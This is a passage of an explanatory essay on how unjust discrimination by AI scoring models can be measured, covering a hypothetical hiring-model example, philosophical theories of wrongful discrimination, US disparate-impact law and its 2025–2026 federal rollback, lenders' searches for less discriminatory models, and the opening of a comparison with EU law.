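# Why unjust discrimination is hard to measure in an AI model

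## What a fairness claim about a model has to specify

A machine learning model finds patterns in records of past cases and uses them to score new ones, for example by estimating how likely an applicant is to do well in a job or a borrower is to repay a loan. Employers, lenders, landlords, insurers and courts use such scores to make decisions about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* traces the modern debate about them to 2016, when the news site ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that many US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Such complaints now fall under the term algorithmic bias, which Birhane (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias*, defines broadly to include prejudice, injustice, inaccuracy and any other disparity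 in performance or outcomes.

Developers, vendors and regulators often want a short assurance that a model does not discriminate unjustly. That claim is incomplete without further details, much as "this medicine is safe" is incomplete without the patient and the dose. It has to specify which decision it covers, which people, whom they are compared with, how discrimination is measured, what counts as a justification, and which law applies. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the standard practice, in which a practitioner picks one metric, computes it on a test set and compares the result with a fixed threshold. This specifies how discrimination is measured but leaves the other five details unstated.

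### One hiring model, two groups

Suppose an employer tests a hiring model on 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and has a performance record for every one of them. (Real employers have such records only for people they hired, so the example is kinder than life.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Good performers, according to past records | 500 | 300 |
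| Applicants the model selects | 500 | 380 |
| Good performers among those it selects | 400 | 240 |

A critic will point out that the model selects 50 per cent of A and only 38 per cent of B. A defender will answer that it selects 80 per cent of the recorded good performers in each group (400 out of 500 in A and 240 out of 300 in B). Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things, and the table is not enough to determine which of them bears on injustice.

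Which group the same figures show to be at a disadvantage also depends on what selection leads to. If it leads to a job interview, the people in B whom the model does not select lose a chance. If the employer used the same scores to pick people for an intrusive background check, selection would be a burden, and any complaint would come from A.

A fairness claim also has to specify which people it covers. The counts describe these 2,000 applicants. If the employer advertises in another city, a different mix of people will apply, and the table will change even though the model stays the same. The claim also has to specify which groups it compares, and that is a choice. A and B might stand for men and women, but every applicant also has an age and a race, and equal figures for men and women can hide a large gap between older women and everyone else.

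A fairness claim has to specify who is compared with whom, and this may be the hardest part to settle. One could compare everyone in group B with everyone in group A, or only applicants with the same qualifications. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a lender who refuses a Black applicant and accepts a white applicant with a higher income. Perhaps the difference in income means the lender has treated different cases differently. But if low income is part of what race consists of in that society, the two applicants may be alike after all. The philosopher Beigang proposes comparing matched pairs who differ only in the trait at issue. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that the trait can be separated so cleanly from a person's other characteristics. Their example is a model that is not given an applicant's sex but learns that a mathematics degree predicts success as a programmer.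 They argue that such a model is not really unaware of sex in a society that steers men towards mathematics and women away from it.

A fairness claim must also specify which reasons can justify a difference in results. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) describes how New York's financial regulator investigated complaints that the Apple Card discriminated against women. The bank could name the factors behind each complainant's result, such as income, debts and missed payments, and the regulator found no unlawful discrimination. Someone who thinks that income or credit history itself reflects past injustice might not accept those factors as sufficient justification, but the regulator could apply the standard set by fair lending law. Another statute may protect other characteristics or allow other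 justifications.

### When a distinction is a wrong

In the most basic sense, to discriminate is only to differentiate, which Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) says in *Wrongful Discrimination* is not wrongful. A hiring model that did not differentiate between applicants would be useless. In his view, it is often wrongful to differentiate between people because they belong to different socially salient groups, meaning groups whose membership shapes how people deal with one another across much of social life. The publisher's summary of *When is Discrimination Wrong?*, by the legal philosopher Hellman, compares a state that refuses driving licences to people under 16 with a company that avoids hiring women between 20 and 40. Both pick people out by a trait, but most people object only to what the company does.

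Philosophers disagree about why discrimination is wrong. A case called "Harmless Termination", from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination*, illustrates the disagreement. A man who dislikes women fires an employee because she is a woman. He convinces her that the reason was poor work, and nobody ever learns otherwise. She soon finds a better-paid job, and the firing does not worsen the position of women as a group. The question is whether he still wronged her.

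Richard Arneson and Lippert-Rasmussen have developed the view that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does, with extra weight for harm to people who are already badly off. This explains why excluding a marginalised group seems worse than excluding a privileged one. It also means that the relevant evidence is about outcomes, which an outsider can collect without knowing anyone's motives. But on this view it is hard to see how discrimination that harms no one could be wrong. Its defenders can say that someone who discriminates harmlessly has a rotten character but does nothing impermissible. Arneson also suggests that a rule against all discrimination may prevent more harm than case-by-case judgement, even if it forbids some harmless acts.

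Others think the example shows that harm isn't what makes discrimination wrong. Larry Alexander at first located the wrong in the discriminator's false belief that the victim has lower moral worth. Benjamin Eidelson locates it in the discriminator's deliberation. In his view, the man gave her interests less weight because of her sex, which was no reason to do so, and that disrespects her whatever happens afterwards. Both accounts have to explain why a bad motive would make an otherwise permissible firing impermissible, since saving a drowning stranger is permissible even if the rescuer only hopes for a reward. T. M. Scanlon, who argued that motives generally don't determine whether an act is permissible, treats discrimination as an exception. Alexander came to think that this objection defeats the disrespect account altogether.

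Hellman argues that drawing a distinction between people is wrong when it demeans any of those it affects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that an act demeans people when the actor has power over them and the act's public meaning, given a history of mistreatment, is that they are not moral equals. This requires neither a hostile motive nor an injury, so the secret firing could in principle be wrong on her account, although it is odd to say that a reason nobody will ever discover has a public meaning. Eidelson doubts that social meaning matters by itself. A tourist who innocently utters a slur and hurts nobody has broken a convention but hardly seems to have wronged anyone.

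In *Faces of Inequality*, the legal philosopher Sophia Moreau locates the wrong of discrimination in a failure to treat people as equals. She describes three forms of this failure, any one of which is enough to make a practice wrong. A practice can push a group into a lower social standing. It can deny people deliberative freedom, the freedom to decide where to work or how to dress without always having to treat their race or sex as a disadvantage. Or it can cut them off from goods they need to take part in their society as equals. The secret firing seems to do none of these, because the example stipulates that it has no such effects. Moreau could reply, as she argues in the book's opening chapter, *A Question of Inequality*, that invented cases with no social background will not help us assess what is wrongful. That is a reasonable objection to examples that identify groups only as A and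 B.

A simpler view is that discrimination means treating people differently because of traits that are irrelevant to the decision. Moreau, who rejects this view, finds it in American constitutional scholarship, including the work of Paul Brest. On this view, the secret firing is clearly wrong. Rejecting a white university applicant because of race is also just as wrong as rejecting a Black applicant because of race, even where the policy aims to help a disadvantaged minority. Many people hold the view because it gives everyone the same protection and no official has to rank groups by how much they have suffered. Moreau objects that we are often troubled by something other than irrelevance. When medical staff refuse to treat complications from a trans patient's surgery, both sides agree that gender identity is relevant to the decision, and the complaint is that the staff treat the patient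 as less than other patients. Another example, from the encyclopedia, is a restaurant owner who will not hire people of a certain race because his customers are racists. Race is relevant to his profits, but the refusal still looks like discrimination.

What an investigator of the hiring model should examine depends on which of these views is right. If harm is what matters, they should track what happens to the rejected applicants from B. On Eidelson's view, they should focus more on whether the people who chose the model gave B's interests due weight. On the irrelevant-trait view, they should examine the model's inputs. Lippert-Rasmussen groups the main accounts under harm, disrespect and unequal social relations, and concludes that they explain algorithmic discrimination less well than they explain some of the classic human cases. He also concludes that the prospects for any single account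 are bleak. If he is right, a claim that a model does not discriminate *unjustly* has to specify the kind of injustice it rules out.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Most anti-discrimination laws recognise two forms of discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of a legally protected characteristic, such as sex, race or age. In an enforcement action that Chien and colleagues collected, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission alleged that a tutoring company's recruiting software automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. Indirect discrimination is applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who fires everyone shorter than five feet ten, which removes far more women than men even though the rule does not mention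 sex. US law has the related categories of disparate treatment and disparate impact.

Discrimination is direct or indirect depending on whether a representation of the trait itself helps explain the disadvantage, not on whether anyone intended it. A manager with a bias he sincerely disowns can discriminate directly without meaning to, and a misogynist can discriminate indirectly by adopting the height rule because he knows it will exclude women. Even if the rule disadvantages women, it might be defensible if the fire service could show that firefighters need to be that tall and that dropping the rule would harm public safety more than keeping it burdens women. Some philosophers would then say that there was no indirect discrimination, and others that there was but the employer had justified it.

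Eidelson goes further and denies that indirect discrimination is discrimination in the full sense. He argues that if every policy that leaves a disadvantaged group worse off counted, a government that failed to raise funding for middle schools would be discriminating. He accepts that a state can still have good reasons to prohibit such effects. Moreau sees direct and indirect discrimination as continuous, because either can fail to treat people as equals. The dispute matters for models because they seldom have anything like a motive but easily produce effects like those of the height rule.

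Models also blur the boundary between direct and indirect discrimination. A model may use a feature that every member of a group has and nobody else does. Such a model never represents the group, but its results are the same as if it did. Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen classify the use of these perfect proxies as a third kind of discrimination, neither direct nor indirect. In the hiring example, a model that reads group membership and a model that has never seen it could both produce the counts in the table, so the counts alone cannot show which form, if either, is present.

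### Model, system and decision

The model gives each applicant a score. The employer then sets a cut-off and decides whether a recruiter may overrule it and what happens to applicants who fall below it. The system is the model together with these rules. The decision is what one applicant gets, such as an interview or a rejection letter. The statement "the model selects 500" depends on a cut-off, so if the employer lowers it, the counts change even though the model is the same.

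Whether a pattern of errors is unfair can depend on how a model's scores are used. If a high COMPAS score sends people to prison, mistaken high scores that fall more often on Black defendants look unfair to them. If the same score brought an offer of helpful services, the same mistakes would not wrong them in that way. The people using a model can also add a disparity that inspecting the model would not reveal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Albright's finding that judges who were free to depart from a risk tool's bail recommendations did so more often against Black defendants, imposing cash bail where the tool had not recommended it. Disparities can also come from people who don't use the model's output at all. Lambrecht and Tucker studied an advertisement for science and technology careers that reached more men than women, although its designers meant it to be neutral.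 They concluded that other advertisers had outbid it for women's attention.

A developer who sells one model to many customers has little control over how they use it. Chien and colleagues examined 15 US enforcement actions over algorithms, including ones used for tenant screening, housing advertisements, insurance fraud checks and parole. They also describe how a single credit score can be used in separate decisions about jobs, insurance and housing. Earlier researchers gave the name "portability trap" to the mistake of overlooking the risks of moving an algorithm from one setting to another.

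Some philosophers think that a model can be fair or unfair in itself. Brian Hedden imagines people divided between two rooms, with no history between the groups, and argues that one statistical condition is necessary for fairness: a given score should be equally strong evidence in each group. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70 per cent chance of success for people in one room and 50 per cent for people in the other, the algorithm would be treating people differently because of their room, whatever anyone later did with the scores. Eva also describes algorithms as intrinsically fair or unfair, but proposes a different test. This view is attractive for developers because they could check such a condition on suitable data before they have any customers.

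Lily Hu replies that unless the predictions are perfect, a score that means the same for men and women, or for Black and white people, will not mean the same for every other group those people belong to. Lazar and Stone argue that background injustice can itself give us reason to care when a model works less well for a disadvantaged group, a reason that would not arise between two rooms of strangers. Even if Hedden is right that fairness requires his condition, meeting it does not show that a cut-off is defensible or that an employer has good grounds for using the score at all. A developer who has met it can truthfully say that the scores mean the same thing for the groups it tested, on the data it used, but cannot conclude from this alone that the model does not discriminate unjustly.

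## The test in United States law and how it has changed

Anti-discrimination statutes supply some of the details that a bare claim of fairness leaves out. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against discrimination at work, specifies the decision (employment) and the protected characteristics (race, colour, religion, sex and national origin). The Fair Housing Act of 1968 does the same for renting, buying and financing a home, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 does so for loans of every kind. The protected characteristics differ between statutes; the credit statute also covers age and marital status, for example, while a separate employment statute protects workers aged 40 and over.

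An employer can violate Title VII through disparate treatment or disparate impact, the rough US equivalents of direct and indirect discrimination. Both sides of the current dispute accept the ban on disparate treatment but disagree about disparate impact. Since April 2025, several federal agencies have stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules, although Congress has not changed the statutes.

### Disparate treatment

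Title VII forbids an employer to disadvantage anyone "because of" a protected characteristic. In the hiring example, an employer would break this rule by giving the model each applicant's group and letting it mark down members of B, or by choosing a neutral feature, such as a postcode, in order to keep B out. The employer cannot defend intentional discrimination as a business necessity. A narrow exception lets employers require a particular religion, sex or national origin where it is genuinely necessary for the job, but the exception does not extend to race.

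Employers rarely admit to a discriminatory motive, so courts infer it from the circumstances, and statistics can be part of the evidence. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court accepted hiring figures together with workers' accounts of how the company had treated them. The counts in the hiring example could therefore support a claim of disparate treatment, but a court would probably want other evidence too, such as an email or an unexplained change to the cut-off.

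In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups have the same protection as everyone else and do not have to meet any extra requirement to bring a disparate treatment claim. An employer who noticed the gap between A and B and added points to the score of everyone in B would risk a claim from the people in A who lost places.

### Disparate impact, step by step

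The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a formal opinion by the Justice Department lawyers who advise the executive branch, is the most detailed official attack on disparate impact and a useful guide to the doctrine's history. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), Duke Power required workers to have a high-school diploma or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers more often than white ones, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because it read Title VII as also covering practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

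In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Court made disparate impact claims harder to win. The workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery were mostly non-white, while the company's better jobs went mostly to white people. The Court held that this imbalance was not enough, and that the workers had to identify the specific practice that caused it. It reasoned that employers could otherwise protect themselves only by adopting racial quotas. It also required the workers to persuade the judge that the company's justification failed. Congress reversed that last requirement in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII and kept the requirement to identify a practice.

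First, the applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. In the hiring example, the practice would be the model's score together with the employer's cut-off, and the disparity would be selection rates of 50 per cent for A and 38 per cent for B. If recruiters can overrule the model, the applicant must separate their effect from the model's, unless the two cannot be separated. The employer might answer that the model did not cause the disparity, because past records already show 50 per cent of A and only 30 per cent of B performing well. But the company in *Griggs* lost even though the gap there also began outside the company, in segregated schools. How far an employer can rely on outside causes is one of the main points in dispute today.

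If the applicant succeeds, the employer must show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The statute does not define these words. Since 1978 the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted jointly, have told employers how to meet the standard. (They also contain the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for deciding which disparities matter.) An employer whose screen has an adverse impact is supposed to validate it in one of three ways:

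- Criterion-related validity means that data show the screen predicts important elements of how people do the job.
- Content validity means that the screen samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist.
- Construct validity means that it measures a trait, such as attention to detail, that the employer has shown to be important for the job.

The hiring model seems to do well on the first of these. Of the 880 people it selects, 640 (about 73 per cent) are good performers, compared with only 160 (about 14 per cent) of the 1,120 it rejects. This is strong evidence that the scores track the performance records, but it doesn't show whether the records reflect performance fairly.

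Even then the applicant can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its purpose with a smaller disparity. Suppose the applicant's expert builds a second version of the model. It also selects 880 people, but 480 from A and 400 from B, and 634 of them are good performers instead of 640. The gap in selection rates falls from 12 percentage points to 8. Whether the second model counts as a less discriminatory alternative, despite performing slightly worse, depends on how strictly a court compares the two.

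An employer who sees a disparity cannot always act on it. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did better than others, then threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The Court did not decide whether even a strong basis would satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. In a concurrence, Justice Scalia predicted that the Court would eventually have to resolve the conflict between that guarantee and disparate impact.

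The Court still extended the doctrine six years later in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a case about how a state agency distributed tax credits for low-income housing. The Court held that people can bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, but with limits. A statistical gap alone is not enough. The plaintiff must show that the defendant's policy caused it, and the defendant must have room to explain the valid interest that the policy serves. The Court warned that defendants might adopt quotas without such limits. Defenders of the doctrine now cite the case for its result, while critics cite the warning about quotas.

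### How lenders search for a less discriminatory model

The third step is hardest for an outsider, who may not have the model or the data needed to build an alternative. Lenders have both, and federal examiners have for years expected them to look for alternatives. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how lenders do this. The researchers had contacted more than 100 practitioners, many through their own networks. They interviewed nobody from smaller institutions or state regulators, and they acknowledge that interviewees may have left things out or tried to look good. The paper describes established programmes shortly before the federal government began to dismantle the rules behind them.

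A lender typically starts by rating each model for risk. A model that decides who gets a loan, or at what price, ranks near the top. Reviewers then check its input features to guard against disparate treatment. A former regulator described lists in three colours: red features are banned, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible relation to creditworthiness. Lenders also test the riskiest models for disparate impact, which might mean comparing approval rates or average scores between groups.

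This test requires data that lenders often don't have. Except for mortgages, they generally don't know their borrowers' race. Many therefore estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses a person's surname and address to calculate a probability for each racial group. Black and colleagues found that lenders were comfortable with the method because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, had described it in a white paper. The method gives lenders less reason to ask people directly, and a measured gap between groups may reflect errors in guessing who belongs to them. No comparable method exists for most other characteristics, such as disability, so a gap that affects disabled borrowers may never be detected.

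If the test shows a disparity, most lenders in the study look for an alternative model using "drop-one" analysis. They remove one feature, retrain the model, check whether the disparity has narrowed, and repeat this for the next feature. Several engineers thought that this method no longer works for complex models. When many features overlap, the remaining ones can carry much of the information in the one removed. A few lenders instead train thousands of candidate models with different features and settings, then choose the one with the smallest disparity among those that perform within 1 or 2 per cent of the best. Some legal departments accept this because the lenders use demographic data only to compare finished models, and never in the models themselves.

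The second version of the hiring model, which finds six fewer good performers out of 640, would fall within that tolerance. Other lenders would reject it, and some allow no loss of performance at all. One interviewee had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in a standard accuracy measure was meaningful. Another interviewee pointed out that lenders let a model's performance drift by 2.5 or even 5 per cent before they retrain it, and asked why they would not accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. Business executives make the final decision, and they can decide that an alternative isn't worth adopting and accept the legal risk.

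Fear of disparate treatment claims also makes the search less effective. Many lenders keep demographic data away from the people who build models, and some do not let them see the test results. One engineer described being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Another institution gave its modellers a tool that estimates bias but limited how many times they could run it, in case they used repeated runs to work out the demographic data.

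Lenders also differ on what counts as a disparity. One lender compares its model's predictions with each group's past default rates and treats the model as low risk if it does not widen the existing difference. The hiring model would count as low risk by that standard, since it turns a 20-point gap in recorded performance into a 12-point gap in selection. But the usual standard compares selection rates, so the employer still has to justify the 12-point gap.

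Interviewees said lenders did all this work mainly because a regulator might examine them, and less because of private lawsuits. Examiners can inspect a lender even if nobody has complained. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, relies almost entirely on complaints, so an employer with the same model faces no comparable routine check. Oversight of lenders also depends on what examiners choose to ask for. Interviewees said lenders concentrated on race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, and the CFPB was able to end most of its statistical reviews with a memo.

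### The federal retreat

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025. It set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. The order binds federal agencies, but it cannot repeal a statute or stop a private lawsuit. The EEOC then stopped its disparate impact investigations. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, an analysis by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic appointee, denounced the agency's enforcement plan and pointed to the growing use of AI tools in employment decisions. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed parts of its rules for organisations that receive federal funds, arguing that the underlying statute bans only intentional discrimination.

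The next change was to credit rules. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had long included an "effects test". A lender whose neutral policy burdened a protected group had to show that the policy met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet by means with a less disparate impact. On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a rule removing the test, and the rule took effect on 21 July. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that lenders still may not use a neutral criterion as a proxy if they design or apply it intending to favour or disfavour a protected group.

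The new rule changes the regulation, but a court can still decide that the statute itself covers disparate impact. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently found that it does. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency that also enforces the credit statute, replies that none of those courts applied the textual analysis that the Supreme Court set out in *Inclusive Communities*. The Office of Legal Counsel reached the same conclusion as the CFPB in a separate opinion of 12 June 2026.

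The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion on Title VII, dated 9 June 2026, answers a request from Andrea Lucas, the chair of the EEOC. Starting from *Ricci*, the Office contends that almost every hiring practice has a disparate impact on some group, so employers who fear liability will watch their racial results and adjust their decisions to improve them. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, and in the Office's view it also forbids the government to pressure private employers into doing so. To avoid this conflict, the Office reads Title VII's disparate impact provisions narrowly, as a way of detecting practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination, and does not conclude that they are void. The Supreme Court had read part of the Voting Rights Act in a similar way earlier in 2026, in *Louisiana v. Callais*.

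This reading makes every step harder for the applicant:

| Step | The EEOC's Guidelines of 1978 | The Office of Legal Counsel in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The employer investigates which part of its process produces the disparity | The applicant proves that the practice itself, and no outside factor, caused it |
| Justification | The employer validates the screen | The employer shows that the screen is rational or helpful, and the law presumes that common screens are job-related |
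| Alternative | The employer looks for one as part of validation | The applicant proves that one exists, works equally well and costs no more |

The change to the second step is probably the most important. The Office presumes that background checks, aptitude tests and SAT scores are job-related, and would impose liability only for practices with no plausible connection to the job. Its list does not include algorithmic scores, but a model trained to predict job performance would presumably pass easily. The Office also objects to the amount of paperwork in the Guidelines, which list 34 essential items of documentation for a criterion-related study alone. But the Office's reading of "business necessity" is open to challenge. Congress stated in the 1991 Act that it meant to restore the concept as the Supreme Court had used it in *Griggs* and other cases before *Wards Cove*. The company in *Griggs*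 lost over a diploma requirement and an aptitude test.

On the third step, the Office reasons that an employer who refuses an equally good alternative with a smaller disparity may well want the disparity, while one who refuses a costlier alternative probably just wants to avoid the cost. On this reading, the second version of the hiring model would not count as an equally good alternative, because it loses six good performers.

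The Justice Department announced that businesses could now use such tests without fear of violating Title VII merely because groups have different results. Lawyers who advise employers have been more cautious. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) warns that the opinion does not have the force of law and that employers can still be liable. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) likewise reported that the opinion does not free employers from monitoring their selection tools. Judges do not have to follow such opinions, although federal agencies treat them as authoritative.

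On 7 August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a policy statement against bringing any disparate impact claims. It had previously brought them against car dealers under the credit statute and Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair" business practices. The FTC now argues that Section 5 cannot be an anti-discrimination law, because it does not specify a sector, the protected groups, the kind of discrimination or the possible justifications. Anyone making a fairness claim about a model has to specify much the same details. The policy statement does not bind the public or the FTC, and it does not override state law. The FTC says it will still bring disparate treatment cases under the credit statute.

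The EEOC has been withdrawing its guidance. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, it rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action on 6 July 2026 and placed the Uniform Guidelines on its list of rules to rescind. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines had gone to the White House for review. The proposal does not itself repeal them. If they were repealed, the three steps would remain in the statute, but employers would mainly lose an official account of how to prove that a screen is job-related.

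On 28 October the Commission also voted 2–1 to rescind its guidance on applicants with criminal records, as Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. It has proposed, by the same margin, to end employers' annual reports on the demographic make-up of their workforce. Seyfarth, another law firm, notes that the reporting duty continues until the agency issues a final rule. If the reports end, outsiders will have one less way to notice a disparity.

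### The case against disparate impact and the case for it

The main objection to the doctrine is that it produces the discrimination it is supposed to prevent. In *Ricci*, Justice Scalia wrote that it puts "a racial thumb on the scales", because employers have to examine the racial results of their policies and base decisions on them. A person who loses a promotion because of such a decision has done nothing wrong and may never learn the reason. If discrimination is treating people differently because of an irrelevant trait, that person is wronged as much as someone openly refused a promotion because of race.

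Critics add that the doctrine holds the wrong party responsible. Justice Thomas, dissenting in *Inclusive Communities*, argued that its supporters assume an institution caused its disparities, when these may reflect differences that exist elsewhere. If schools have prepared group B badly, an employer that tests for the skills it needs did not create that problem and may be unable to solve it. The Federal Trade Commission makes the related complaint that a finding of disparate impact carries the stigma of an accusation of racism, even though nobody has shown a racist motive.

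The law professor Gail Heriot argues in *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal* (2020) that the doctrine is too broad, because nearly every job qualification puts some racial, religious, sex or national-origin group at a disadvantage. She once offered to give $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who could show her a qualification that had mattered in a real case and disadvantaged no such group, and she reports that she has not had to pay. If she is right, enforcement agencies can target almost any employer. The business necessity defence is supposed to prevent this, but critics say that many employers do not trust it and act as though they had no defence.

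Defenders think the critics overlook the purpose of the second step. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC before Lucas, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) that the legal test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. On this view, it matters little that nearly every screen has some disparate impact, because an employer can justify a good screen but not one that rejects people for reasons unrelated to the work. Removing a bad screen helps everyone it wrongly excluded, including people outside the group that complained.

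Disparate impact doctrine also covers barriers that nobody intended. Burrows warns that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that no one, including the employer, can adequately explain. Suppose a vendor trains a model on the records of a mostly white workforce, and an employer buys it in good faith. The model marks down qualified Black applicants because of a pattern in those records. Without disparate impact, the rejected applicants would have to show that someone had a discriminatory motive, and it may be that no one did. Critics answer that courts have long experience of seeing through neutral excuses, but that experience helps only when there is a hidden motive to find.

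The lending interviews provide some evidence on both sides' predictions about how institutions behave. If disparate impact rules pushed institutions strongly towards racial balancing, we would expect to see it among lenders, who had faced such rules and regular examinations for decades. Black and colleagues mostly found the opposite. Lenders kept race away from their modellers, often refused even a tiny loss of accuracy, and accepted large disparities once they had documented a business reason. This counts against the strongest form of the critics' prediction, although 35 interviews cannot settle the matter and employers may behave differently from banks. The interviews also provide little support for the rules' defenders. Many lenders seemed to search for alternatives mainly to satisfy an examiner, and the researchers did not measure how much the searches reduced disparities. Many interviewees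 said regulators had given them little concrete guidance on how to test for disparities or how much performance to give up to reduce them, which fits the critics' point about official discretion. Some, however, had used that freedom to try methods they found more effective.

### What survives

An applicant who believes that a hiring model has a disparate impact can still sue the employer under Title VII. *Griggs* and the 1991 Act remain in force, and judges do not have to adopt the Office of Legal Counsel's narrower reading, though employers will ask them to. A private plaintiff also has to find a lawyer, obtain the employer's data and pay an expert, without the help of a federal investigation. Age claims are more secure, because the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact under the age discrimination statute in 2005 and the Office expressly did not address that statute.

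*Inclusive Communities* still allows disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, including claims over mortgages. Cooley advises lenders that they may be liable under that act and state lending laws for effects that Regulation B no longer covers.

States can go further than the federal government. California's employment regulations on automated decision systems took effect on 1 October 2025. They apply the state's ban on discrimination, including disparate impact, to tools that screen or rank applicants, and they require employers to keep the related records for four years. An employer can cite careful testing for bias in its defence, and a claimant can cite a failure to test. The federal changes do not repeal these rules.

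The Supreme Court may soon affect the boundary between the two doctrines. On 19 October 2026 it agreed to hear a challenge to admissions at four selective public middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. Balingit (2026), in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, reports that students from more affluent schools, where Asian American students are concentrated, need higher test scores to enter the admissions lottery. A group of parents claims that the district designed this neutral-looking policy to admit more Black and Latino students. Lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American students were not under-represented compared with the applicant pool. The justices will decide whether people who say such a policy targets them must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination.

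This case concerns intentional discrimination by a public body, so it will not directly decide what Title VII requires, but Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that it could influence employment law. A broad ruling for the parents might make it riskier to search for less discriminatory models. An employer who replaced the first version of the hiring model with the second to narrow a racial gap would also be choosing a neutral-looking rule for its effect on racial groups. A rejected applicant from A might bring the parents' argument against that employer.

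### One model under several laws

Suppose one vendor sells the same scoring model to an employer, a credit card company and a mortgage lender. Each customer selects 50 per cent of white applicants and 38 per cent of Black applicants, and each turns down a version with a smaller gap because it is slightly less accurate. None of them intends to disadvantage anyone.

| Use | Federal enforcement at the start of 2025 | Federal enforcement in December 2026 | A rejected applicant in December 2026 |
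|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | The EEOC could investigate the disparity | The EEOC has stopped such investigations | Can sue under Title VII |
| Credit card | Regulation B included the effects test | Regulation B excludes it | Must persuade a court that the credit statute itself covers disparate impact |
| Mortgage | Regulation B and the Fair Housing Act both applied | The Fair Housing Act still applies, but agencies have orders to give such cases low priority | Can sue under the Fair Housing Act |

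The result can also vary within a single row. A judge who follows the Office of Legal Counsel would probably rule for the employer, because the alternative finds six fewer good performers. A judge who takes the older view of business necessity might decide that a loss of less than 1 per cent is too small to justify the larger disparity. If the two groups were younger and older workers, the Office's opinion would not apply, and the employer would have to defend itself under the age discrimination statute. An applicant in California could also bring a state claim, and the employer would have to produce its records and show what testing it had done.

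## The tests in Europe, Britain, Canada and South Africa

Suppose the same vendor sells its hiring model to employers in Berlin, Manchester, Toronto and Johannesburg, and each employer selects 50 per cent of group A and 38 per cent of group B. In any of these cities, a rejected applicant can complain of indirect discrimination without showing that anyone intended it, as with disparate impact in the United States. But once the applicant has shown a disparity, employers outside the United States usually have more to prove. None of the four legal systems has a fixed number that separates a lawful gap from an unlawful one.

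### What EU law covers

*Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), known as the Race Equality Directive, bans discrimination by race or ethnic origin in work, education, social protection, housing and other goods and services. Three more directives cover sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Directives require EU member states to pass laws that meet a minimum standard, and many states go further. An applicant in Berlin therefore relies on German law, which German courts interpret in line with the directives.

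The directives protect all six characteristics at work, but only sex and race or ethnic origin in loans and other services. If A and B were younger and older people, a 12-point gap could breach the directives in hiring. In lending, it could be unlawful only if national law added age. Disadvantaging poor people would not in itself breach the directives in either hiring or lending. *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act* (2025) notes that socio-economic status is missing from the treaty article that lists the grounds on which the EU can legislate against discrimination.

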